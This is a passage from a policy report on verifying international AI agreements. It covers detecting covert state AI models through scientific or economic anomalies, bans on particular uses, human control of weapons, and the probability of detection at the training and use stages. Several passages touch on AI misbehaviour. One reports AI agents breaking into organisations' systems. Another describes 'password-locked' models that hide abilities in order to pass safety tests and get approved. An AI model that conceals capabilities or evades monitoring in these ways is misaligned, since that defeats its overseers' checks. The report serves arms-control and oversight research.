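Counting only the intrusions that victims discovered themselves would have given a misleading picture of 2026. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to search its past records. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, on around 7,000 chips, which is more than the covert factory in the opening example had for training its model.

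This kind of search can find cases that the victims missed, which is rarely possible with the arms control record. The most useful figure would be the share of those 100 organisations that had noticed something before OpenAI contacted them. A covert owner would have to use its model very sparingly if that share were 80%, but could use it a good deal more if the share were 5%.

Even that share would leave some cases out. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025 and can find only the incidents that its software recognises in the logs. KBC reports that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government sites, which is reassuring if the search was reliable. States that use AI to spy on one another don't publish their logs, so nobody outside them can say how many such operations took place in 2026 or how many of the victims know about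 them.

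## Economic and scientific anomalies as evidence of an undeclared model

A state that uses a covert model may reveal it through unusual achievements, even if nobody finds its chips or traces its break-ins. If a country's mathematicians usually solve about five famous open problems a year and one year solve sixty, other states might suspect that an undeclared model helped them. An unexplained run of patents, weapons tests, trading profits or economic growth could raise the same suspicion.

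An anomaly is strong evidence of a forbidden model only if it would rarely occur without one. Sixty proofs would be strong evidence if no permitted AI could do research mathematics, but by 2026 several companies' models could. The owner can also keep some results secret, such as a proof, but it can't hide an economy that has doubled in size.

### What outsiders can measure

The indicators differ in who collects the data, how soon outsiders see them and what else could explain a jump.

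| Indicator | Data source | Usual delay | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Patent offices | 18 months from filing; secret military patents may never appear | Subsidies, new filing rules, splitting one invention into several applications |
| Proofs and scientific papers | Preprint servers, journals | Days for preprints, months to years for journals | A new method, more funding, permitted AI |
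| Weapons tests | Satellites, radar, seismic stations | Minutes to days to detect, sometimes years to interpret | An old programme maturing, stolen or purchased designs |
| Trading profits | Exchange records, company accounts | Same day for the exchange, months for accounts; private funds may publish nothing | Luck, inside information, riskier bets |
| Economic growth | National statistics, trading partners' customs data | Weeks to months, then years of revisions | Recovery from a slump, heavy investment, false statistics |

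These delays can use up much of the response window. If a state starts using its model in January and files the first resulting patents in June, the applications appear in December of the following year, almost two years after the model's first use. Trading data are available sooner, but an exchange shares them with its own regulator, which may work for the government under suspicion.

Luck also produces remarkable results when there are many candidates. If 1,000 investment funds each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about one will beat it ten years in a row.

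### An anonymous Go champion

In at least one case, results quickly exposed an AI. On 29 December 2016, an unknown player began beating professionals at the board game Go online. Playing as "Magister" and then "Master", it had won 60 games in a row by 4 January. DeepMind, Google's AI company, then identified the player as a new version of its program AlphaGo.

Many players had already guessed that Master was a machine. Even someone who beat top professionals in 90% of games would win 60 in a row, as Master did, only about once in 560 attempts, and no person was that dominant. The games were public and the opponents' strength was well known, so few other explanations were plausible. DeepMind was an obvious suspect because an earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but its involvement was confirmed only when it announced that Master was AlphaGo.

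Searching for the hardware would have been hopeless, because DeepMind's program Master ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips. But DeepMind made no effort to keep the results believable. It could have had Master play fewer games and lose some on purpose.

### Occasional help at chess

Chess programs are much stronger than any person, so players can cheat by secretly consulting one, and organisers have to catch them. Analysts compare a player's moves with the program's choices. They check whether the moves match more often than chance would explain, given the player's rating and the difficulty of the positions.

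Suppose a grandmaster normally picks the program's first choice in 55% of positions. In 300 positions from ten games, analysts would expect about 165 matches, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of 8.6.

| Moves taken from the program | Expected matches | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 300 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 210 | 5.2 |
| 10, or one per game | 169.5 | 0.5 |

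The last player looks the same as an honest player having a slightly better week than usual. Yet one hint at the critical moment can decide a game between strong players. Organisers can't solve this by lowering the threshold for suspicion. About one honest player in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above normal by chance, so screening 100,000 honest players at that threshold would flag about 135 of them.

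Officials can still use statistics to decide where to look. The grandmaster Igors Rausis reached the world's top hundred in his late fifties, an age at which most players decline, and officials began to watch him. Much better evidence than his rating came in 2019, when a phone was found in a toilet he had used during a tournament and he then admitted cheating.

### Telltale words in biomedical papers

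Researchers have also measured AI use across a whole field of science from the words that language models favour. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. An earlier draft by the same team, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), sets out the method:

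1. Count the share of abstracts that contain a given word each year.
2. Extend the word's trend from 2021–22 to 2024, to estimate how common it would have been without language models.
3. Subtract the expected share from the actual one. If nothing else changed, at least that share of abstracts went through a model.
4. Repeat this for groups of words, since an abstract that lacks one may contain another.

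"Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. New words had also spread during the Covid pandemic, but those were about the subject, such as "remdesivir", the name of a drug. The new words of 2024 nearly all concerned style, which a new research topic couldn't explain. In the published version, Kobak and colleagues conclude that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model, and 40% in some groups of papers.

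Monitors might like this method because it compares a field with its own past, so it needs no sample of the model's writing. By contrast, the chemists who traced Syria's sarin had to compare it with Syria's declared stock.

However, 13.5% was only a minimum, and the true figure was probably more than twice as high. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) improved the calculation. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. That 33% would have contained the word anyway, so they can't reveal any change. The extra 17 points must come from the other 67%, so models had altered at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of the abstracts. The most informative group of words gives higher estimates: 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers for 2024, and 89% of full papers for December 2025.

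Both methods become less reliable over time. People may pick up the models' style or avoid words that have become notorious, and Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger. Careful authors can also escape notice. The estimated share of papers written with a model's help in 2025 is 85% for South Korea but 28% for the United Kingdom. The gap may partly reflect real differences in use, but the team's earlier draft suggests that native speakers may be better at removing unnatural words.

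A government could give that job to an editor. Permitted models are already involved in most biomedical papers, so monitors would struggle to pick out the contribution of one more. Word counts can show that models have changed a body of literature, but not which model was used or which papers it helped to write.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI itself disclosed the largest scientific anomaly of 2026. On 6 October, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

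OpenAI had made smaller announcements earlier in the year. In May, it reported that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding those ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model.

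The October manuscripts also needed little computing power. OpenAI says the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If all 4,000 problems took that long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 17 sessions running side by side for a month. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips a session uses, but if each one occupied a whole eight-chip server, the project would have needed about 130 chips for that month. Some problems took much longer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids, in September, after 88 hours of work by the model and 17 more of formalisation and checking. Even so, a covert project like this could run on far too few chips for most monitoring methods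 to detect.

An undeclared model's results would therefore be the best chance of noticing it, but its owner decides whether and how to publish them. If OpenAI had wanted to hide its model, it could have released one proof a month under the names of different mathematicians, or none at all. A state interested in codes or weapons has no reason to publish its mathematics.

It also takes time to establish that a surge is real. In October 2025, a claim circulated that an OpenAI model had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the solutions were already in the literature, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results of August 2026 used recent ideas without properly citing them. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised fourteen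 others.

Some of this checking is getting faster. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Confirming that a proof is valid doesn't show that the result is new or important, or who found it.

Outsiders couldn't verify where the manuscripts came from, even with OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Anonymous proofs would be even harder to attribute. Anthropic and Google also report advances in mathematics,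 one of them by an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

### Heavy use that barely shows in the totals

Open, widespread use of AI is hard to find in economic statistics, so rivals would probably struggle to detect a covert model there, even if it made a whole economy more productive.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes developers saved by 40%. Adding interactive agents increased the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous ones increased it to 180%. The gains shrank at each later stage of the work. Developers started about 50% more projects but released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. App stores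 had moderately more new apps, but people didn't use apps more than before.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, because people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For example, if AI and people start out contributing equally to a product, then under the standard formula for this elasticity, doubling the AI effort raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%. Beyond that, extra AI effort adds almost nothing until people also do more.

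Surveys of companies show a similar gap. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive, but the share who say it has contributed to their organisation's operating profit is essentially the same as a year earlier, even though companies were still adopting AI. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of large companies using AI agents on a wide scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40%.

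A state that spread its covert model across ordinary offices would probably run into the same bottlenecks, so monitors shouldn't take flat growth figures as a sign that no such model exists. A state that aimed the model at one industry and removed the human steps there could get a much larger effect, but in a smaller part of the economy. Monitors would have a better chance of noticing it in that industry's exports than in national output. (A build-out of robots and factories would be easier to see from satellites than from either.)

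### How the CIA misread the Soviet economy

Closed countries are harder to measure. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975, to 50–55 billion rubles. It also raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet gross national product from about 6%, or 8% at most, to 11–13%. The most detailed account is *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), an investigation by the magazine Business Week.

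The CIA got this wrong even though hundreds of economists worked on the Soviet economy. They listed the Soviet arsenal, estimated what each item would cost to make in the United States, and converted the dollars into rubles. The conversion relied on comparisons with civilian goods, using a price list from 1955 with later adjustments. The CIA blamed the error almost entirely on this step. It had thought Soviet arms factories were efficient, but they turned out to need far more resources for each weapon.

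Critics doubted that inefficiency was the whole explanation. The CIA had quadrupled its estimate for weapons and military construction, so inefficiency alone could explain the increase only if Soviet arms factories were a quarter as efficient as the agency had assumed. Some experts thought the CIA had also underestimated the quality or number of the weapons. For example, it learned only after Israel captured many Soviet armoured vehicles in 1973 that they had costly protection against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

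The old figures contained a visible anomaly. The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and its military programmes were at least as large, yet the CIA estimated that both countries spent a similar share of output on defence. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* notes that this "GNP paradox" was frequently mentioned. If the United States spent 6% of its output, the same programmes would take about 12% of an economy half as large, which is close to the CIA's later figure. This calculation is crude because prices and wages differed between the two countries. Officials in the State Department and the Pentagon had argued for years that the CIA's model was wrong.

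The anomaly didn't settle the argument. Two analysts, one from the CIA and one from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), got permission to seek the Soviet government's own secret figures and obtained them. According to a former DIA director, even that evidence was accepted only because James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, insisted on a proper review. One analyst told the magazine, "I doubt we could ever have caught this by economic analysis."

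The agency kept the higher share in a later *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which gives 11–13% for 1967–77. By 1986 the CIA and the DIA thought the share had grown to 15–17% in the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. Estimates still differed widely in 1989, when the Soviet defence minister said 3%, Mikhail Gorbachev said 9%, the American agencies still said 15–17%, and a private American group said more than 20%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*.

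The CIA was wrong by about 6% of GNP on the subject it studied hardest, though analysts today might do better because they have better satellites and far more commercial data. Suppose outsiders know the size of a closed economy only to within 10%, and a covert model adds two percentage points to its annual growth. The extra output would take about five years to exceed the margin of error, and by then it might be too late to respond.

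### Why most anomalies would be innocent

Even when an anomaly is real, most such anomalies may have innocent causes, because most states at any given time are probably not running a covert model. Suppose that, before looking at any results, monitors think there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating. Suppose also that an anomaly of a certain kind appears in 60% of covert cases and 10% of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 such situations:

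- 50 involve a covert model, and 30 of those produce the anomaly
- 950 are innocent, and 95 of those produce the anomaly

Of the 125 anomalies, 30 come from a covert model, so an anomaly raises the chance of a violation from 5% to 24% (30 ÷ 125). The odds are still about three to one that the state is innocent. If no anomaly appears, the chance falls from 5% to 2.3%.

The probability of cheating after an anomaly depends heavily on the monitors' initial estimate. If they start at 1%, the anomaly raises it only to 6%. If other intelligence has already brought them to 20%, the same anomaly raises it to 60%. For monitors who start at 5%, the anomaly raises it to 24%, but only to 7% if a careful owner lets the anomaly appear in 15% of covert cases instead of 60%. All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them, since there is no record of states that did or didn't run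 covert models.

If the anomalies were independent, a second one of the same strength would raise the chance of an undeclared model from 24% to 65%, and a third would raise it to 92%. But anomalies would often share a cause. A generous new science budget, for example, could lead to more patents, more papers and faster growth, and monitors who treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would overestimate the chance of an undeclared model.

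Checking more indicators also raises the risk of a false alarm. If monitors follow 20 independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, an innocent state has an 88% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Monitors could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which indicators to consider and how large a jump counts as evidence.

### Inspecting before accusing

Whether a 24% chance of a violation is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a violation would be ten times as harmful as a needless inspection, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A public accusation may need a much higher threshold. If falsely accusing a state would do ten times as much harm as failing to accuse a guilty one, monitors should wait until they are at least 91% sure. Under these assumptions, one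 anomaly like that in the example would justify an inspection but not an accusation.

An inspection could provide the missing certainty. Suppose inspectors find firm evidence in 70% of covert cases and wrongly think they have found it in 1% of innocent ones. If they follow up all 125 anomalies, they should find evidence in 21 of the 30 covert cases and wrongly think they have found it in about one of the 95 innocent ones. A state where they found evidence would be about 96% likely to be guilty, which would be enough for an accusation. A state where they found nothing would still have a 9% chance of being guilty.

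The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, works on a similar principle. A suspicious tremor is grounds for requesting an inspection, and inspectors then look for the radioactive traces that distinguish a nuclear explosion from an earthquake.

Most economic or scientific anomalies would help inspectors less than a seismic tremor, which has a location. If one institute suddenly produces sixty proofs, inspectors can ask its staff for drafts, failed attempts and records of the computers they used. People who found the proofs themselves would normally have all of these, although a state with time to prepare could forge some. But if the whole economy grows faster than expected, inspectors have no obvious place to visit. The anomaly may justify only asking for an explanation and watching the country's declared data centres more closely.

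## Agreements that limit how AI is used rather than how it is trained

If some uses of AI are easier to detect than its training, states could agree to restrict those uses. Such a rule can also make accusations simpler. If a treaty forbids states to let AI fire nuclear missiles, a state that does so is in breach whether or not it trained the AI legally, so its rivals don't have to work out which model it used.

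An agreement could limit the tasks AI may perform, the models that may run, or the number of copies that may run at once.

| What the agreement limits | Example of a violation | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Software that can launch a missile without an order from a person | Officers and engineers with access; outsiders perhaps never |
| Models | An unapproved model running in a data centre | Monitors at declared sites; staff at hidden ones |
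| Number of copies | An approved model running on twice the permitted chips | Inspectors who count chips |

### Human control of nuclear weapons and military operations

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks. A launch system that AI could trigger by itself would violate this, but satellites can't see software in a bunker. The few people who know how the system works have security clearances and strong reasons to keep quiet. Even after a launch, the victims might not learn whether a person had ordered it.

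The statement also covers only the final decision. AI may still interpret radar data or recommend a response, and an officer who approves every recommendation within ten seconds is arguably in control. War on the Rocks reports that the two countries came close to war in spring 2026 because of false intelligence from an AI. Such a mistake can happen without anyone breaking the 2024 commitment.

Both governments have a reason to keep this promise even if nobody checks, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war by accident. They would have no similar reason to keep a promise not to use a secret model to gain an advantage.

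In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its account of the meeting, China added that AI "must be kept under human control", but didn't say what that rules out. War on the Rocks classes the arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is an example. Such measures can't be enforced, but a rival's departure from the expected behaviour may give some early warning.

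*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it wasn't yet clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Those domestic rules might expose a company that had lost control of an illegal model, but a government running one in secret could choose not to notify the other.

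Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he announced something closer to a limit on use. He told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

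However, VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this point. The leaders did declare in writing, with Vladimir Putin, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

Without a text, it is hard to say what would count as a violation. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which is a much stricter rule. If an admiral orders an attack and AI then chooses every target, the navy has kept the rule about major operations, because a person launched the attack, but it has broken the rule about any decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless states define which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

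### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human approval. Governments have discussed limiting them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other weapons.

Most states want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. But the Convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

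The Convention's review conference in Geneva instead ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Until then, the general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no dedicated treaty limits them.

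Even a strict treaty would be difficult to check from outside, because the same drone can fly under remote control one day and choose its own targets the next. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. If a drone still finds a new target after defenders jam its radio link, they have a clue that it chose the target itself. But an operator may have chosen the target before losing contact, and some drones receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable that defenders can't jam.

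Inspectors could examine the weapon itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, consider four things a state might try to prove to them:

- **The AI can't fire.** Inspectors check that the circuits keep the AI away from the trigger. A separate AI could still send the firing command by radio, though the weapon would then have to stay in contact with it.
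- **The computer is too weak.** The state shows that the weapon lacks the processing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy.
- **The installed model is an approved one.** Inspectors test a model and confirm that the weapon contains it. The owner could replace it with a software update after they leave.
- **The weapon followed the rules in use.** The weapon keeps a record of what it did, and the owner commits to the record in advance with hashes, the short codes described earlier. Inspectors examine the record later, perhaps after the war.

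The two hardware checks look technically possible, but they could reveal details of a weapon's design, and almost any detail could help an enemy defeat it. Armed forces would dislike being prevented from updating software because they update their weapons often. Inspecting records after a delay needs no speculative technology, but somebody has to judge whether each strike was lawful. Human inspectors would learn about the owner's operations and equipment, and nobody has built software that could make the judgment without revealing the same information.

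Harack and colleagues conclude that five years of serious effort could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable, but would make rules on AI weapons only partly verifiable. In the current discussions, states mostly plan to check their own weapons against their own reading of the rules, and other states would see very little of these checks.

### Banned uses in the European Union

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and, with some exceptions, reading people's emotions at work or school. These bans remained in force in late 2026.

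These violations often affect people who can complain, such as an employee whose manager uses software to monitor her mood. Regulators can then demand documents from the company and fine it up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The Act shows that bans on use can work when a regulator enforces them. But no international monitor has comparable powers over a government, and the Act's exemption for military and national security systems would exclude most covert state programmes.

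### Limits on which models may run

If an agreement limited only the tasks AI may be used for, a covert owner could still use its model for research, intelligence or planning. To cover those uses, an agreement could restrict which models may run at all.

Harack and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, which would work much like the list of approved models discussed earlier. The operator would declare a model's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its weights, and identify the chips that would run it. Running a covert model would then be a violation whatever the model was used for. To detect one at a hidden site, however, monitors would first have to find the building or someone who worked there.

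An approved model may also have hidden abilities. Developers can train a model to perform badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password. Such a "password-locked" model could pass its safety tests, get onto the approved list and then do forbidden work. Harack and colleagues think monitors would need to examine how the developer trained the model as well as how it behaves.

A ban on running unknown models on monitored chips might be impractical because so many people adapt open-weight models for lawful work.

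### Limits on how many copies may run

Copies of a model are harder to count than missiles, because one set of weights on a server can handle many users at once. So an agreement would have to limit something other than copies, such as the number of chips or the tokens they produce.

A limit on chips is easier to verify than a limit on tokens. Harack and colleagues consider methods for estimating total computing power relatively mature, and inspectors can count chips without reading anybody's data. But a fixed number of chips allows more AI use as models become more efficient. At the speed in the earlier example, 1,000 H100e can run 10,000 parallel streams. If efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could run 90,000 two years later. A limit on tokens would avoid some of that increase, but monitors would have to measure output at every site, and the same number of tokens might come from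 a better model.

States could also limit how much computation each user can apply to a task, which would restrict long reasoning by permitted models. To enforce this, they would need to identify users reliably across companies. Otherwise, a weapons laboratory could divide its work among many accounts.

### Proposals that cover both training and use

Several proposals combine limits on training with limits on running models. One possible rule in Baker and colleagues' proposal would require states to stop the large-scale deployment of any model that poses unmanageable security risks. New output from that model would be evidence of a violation. They also list risk tests before wide deployment, filters on what users may ask, and limits on models specialised for military purposes.

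Although these rules look quite different, each requires monitors to establish which models, code and data a state used. Equipment that states install to check training could therefore also provide much of what monitors need to check use. This applies only to the large-scale work that the scheme is designed to detect.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a far lower threshold of 16 H100s, which would bring most large-scale use of AI under observation. A state could still run a large model on a single eight-chip server, which falls below that limit. The paper describes many of its thresholds as guesses and says governments would probably divide its contents among several agreements. One of these could be a treaty on use.

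AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In effect, the plan caps how capable AI may become during those years. It relies on putting nearly all chips in monitored places. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that existing models could still run while the plan constrained dangerous new training.

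Under the plan, each country's auditors would watch the other's "white sites", data centres fitted with agreed monitoring equipment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in such sites. By Epoch AI's estimate of China's total, the other 1.5% would be about 30,000 H100e, three times the size of the training cluster in the earlier example.

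### What the ban on using poison gas failed to prevent

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use poison gas in war, but the Protocol didn't forbid them to develop, make or store it. It also provided no inspectors or penalties. Many states reserved the right to retaliate with gas if somebody used it on them first, so they kept stocks and continued their research.

Germany developed the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the late 1930s and produced thousands of tonnes of tabun during the Second World War. The Allies discovered them only in 1945. Germany had the weapon ready for years but didn't use it on the battlefield, probably in part because it feared the Allies would retaliate.

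The Protocol failed to protect victims who couldn't retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Iraq, another member, used mustard gas and tabun against Iran in the 1980s. A United Nations team confirmed the use of both chemicals in 1984, and the Security Council condemned Iraq by name in 1986. Iraq kept using chemical weapons, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of people with them in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Other states had known about the violation in time to respond, but they were unwilling to make Iraq stop.

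The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the development, production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stock in July 2023. The poisonings in Syria and Salisbury show that a ban on possession can fail too. But a member that wants to use gas on a large scale now has to keep or build a secret stock first, and others can look for that stock before anybody is hurt.

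The same solution wouldn't quite work for AI, because inspectors can't confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a model. The nearest equivalents are a ban on training the model, a ban on running it, and control of the chips needed for either.

### The case for and against limiting use

Limits on use prohibit harmful applications of AI without restricting research. A university could train a powerful model to study proteins, for example, as long as nobody used it to design weapons. Such limits can also apply to the use of a stolen or downloaded model, which a ban on training would not cover.

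If an agreement limits only use, states can keep comparable models and respond in kind when another state breaks the rules, as the armies of the Second World War could have done with gas. Under a ban on training, the state that cheats may be the only one with an advanced model. The ability to respond is therefore an advantage of regulating use alone, but only for states rich enough to keep up, and it gives them a reason to continue racing.

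So far, governments have found it easier to discuss use than training. The American and Chinese statements about human control don't require either side to stop building anything. But they leave important terms undefined and don't provide for inspections. Defining those terms or including inspections might have made agreement much harder.

The main argument against relying on limits on use is that a state can train a model legally, store it, and later start breaking the rules within hours, with no forbidden construction or training for others to notice beforehand. Under a ban on training, a state that decided to cheat would at least have to complete a long and expensive project before it benefited.

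Use is also often harder to monitor than training. Harack and colleagues give several reasons:

- People use models in many places and for many purposes, and the same request can be lawful or not depending on who makes it.
- Monitors have to see more private and secret information than they would need to check a training run.
- A small amount of use may be enough to help create a biological or cyber weapon, so a check that covers only a small share of the work could miss it.
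- Most existing methods of confirming which computation took place are much slower than the computation itself, although checking a random sample would reduce the cost.

Limits on use are most promising for actions that others can see or that every government fears, such as an accidental nuclear launch. They are weakest against a government that uses a covert model for its own research and planning. A rule about which models may run would cover that work, but to enforce it, states would need much the same control over chips as for a limit on training.

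## How far a second chance lowers the standard for detecting training

If states expect to catch a covert model in use, they can accept less reliable checks on training. How much less reliable depends on how likely they are to catch the model after missing its training, and on whether rivals would still have time to act.

### What counts as adequate

Arms controllers have rarely demanded certainty. In 1988, when the United States Senate was considering the INF Treaty, the negotiator Paul Nitze described the standard now usually called adequate or effective verification. Under this standard, if the other side broke the treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit of it.

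By this standard, it is acceptable for monitors to miss a few missiles in a warehouse when each side has thousands, but they have failed if they find a large violation a year too late, even if their evidence is good.

Military significance is harder to define for a covert model than for a missile, because the owner can copy one extra model onto every chip it controls. In the calculations below, a violation counts as significant if it could give the owner a lead that rivals can't reverse.

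### Two chances to catch a violator

Let p be the chance that monitors catch a violator during training. Let q be the chance that, after missing the training, they catch the violator during use and in time to respond. The violator escapes only if both checks fail, so

chance of timely detection = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If the states have agreed on a target T for the whole system, training checks must reach

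p = 1 − (1 − T) ÷ (1 − q)

For a 90% target, p must be 0.8 if q is 0.5, and 0.5 if q is 0.8.

| Chance of timely detection in use (q) | Required p for a 90% target | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 90% |

A q of 0.5 doubles the share of training runs that monitors can miss and still meet their target, and a q of 0.8 multiplies it by five. If the target is strict, though, doubling that share lowers the required detection rate for training only slightly, from 99% to 98%. Even that could be worth having, because the last few percentage points require searches for small, well-hidden sites and are probably the most expensive.

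These targets apply to a single violation. If five states each cheat once and the system has a 90% chance of catching each, it has only a 59% chance of catching all five.

### When both checks miss the same states

The q in the formula is the chance of catching the violators that training checks missed, and those aren't typical violators.

Suppose monitors have a 90% chance of catching careless violators at each stage, but only a 20% chance of catching careful ones. If 60% of violators are careless and 40% are careful, the average chance is 62% at each stage. Treating the stages as independent would give an overall detection rate of 1 − 0.38², or 86%. But across both stages, monitors catch 99% of the careless violators and only 36% of the careful ones, so the true rate is 74%.

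In an example with 1,000 violators, monitors miss 380 during training, and 320 of those are careful. During use, monitors catch 118 of the 380, so q is 31%. Testing the method on all violators would mistakenly put q at twice that.

Catching more careless violators would hardly help, because even catching all of them would bring the total to only about 74%. To reach 90%, monitors would have to raise the chance of catching a careful violator from 20% to about 52% at each stage. Careful violators are probably also more dangerous, since a government that is good at hiding a project is likely to be good at using its results.

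Many of the factors that hid a state's training could also hide its use of the model. The state may run the model at the site that analysts overlooked, with the same loyal staff and the same military exemption from inspection.

The overlapping methods that Wasil and colleagues describe cover each other's gaps only if the gaps are in different places, as they sometimes are. A state that trains its model deep in a mountain, with no outside connection, hides the training well but has to carry every task in and every answer out when it uses the model. Suppose half of violators face a 90% chance of detection during training and 30% during use, and the other half face the reverse. The average chance is then 60% at each stage. Combining those averages as if the stages were independent would give an 84% overall chance of detection, but the true figure is 93%.

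So monitors who want a useful second chance should favour methods that don't depend on finding the site. For example, they might recruit sources among the officials who receive the model's work, because those officials may have had no part in its training.

### How the response window changes q

A discovery counts only if enough of the response window remains for a response. If discoveries come at random, at an average rate of r a year, then

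q = 1 − e^(−r × (W − R))

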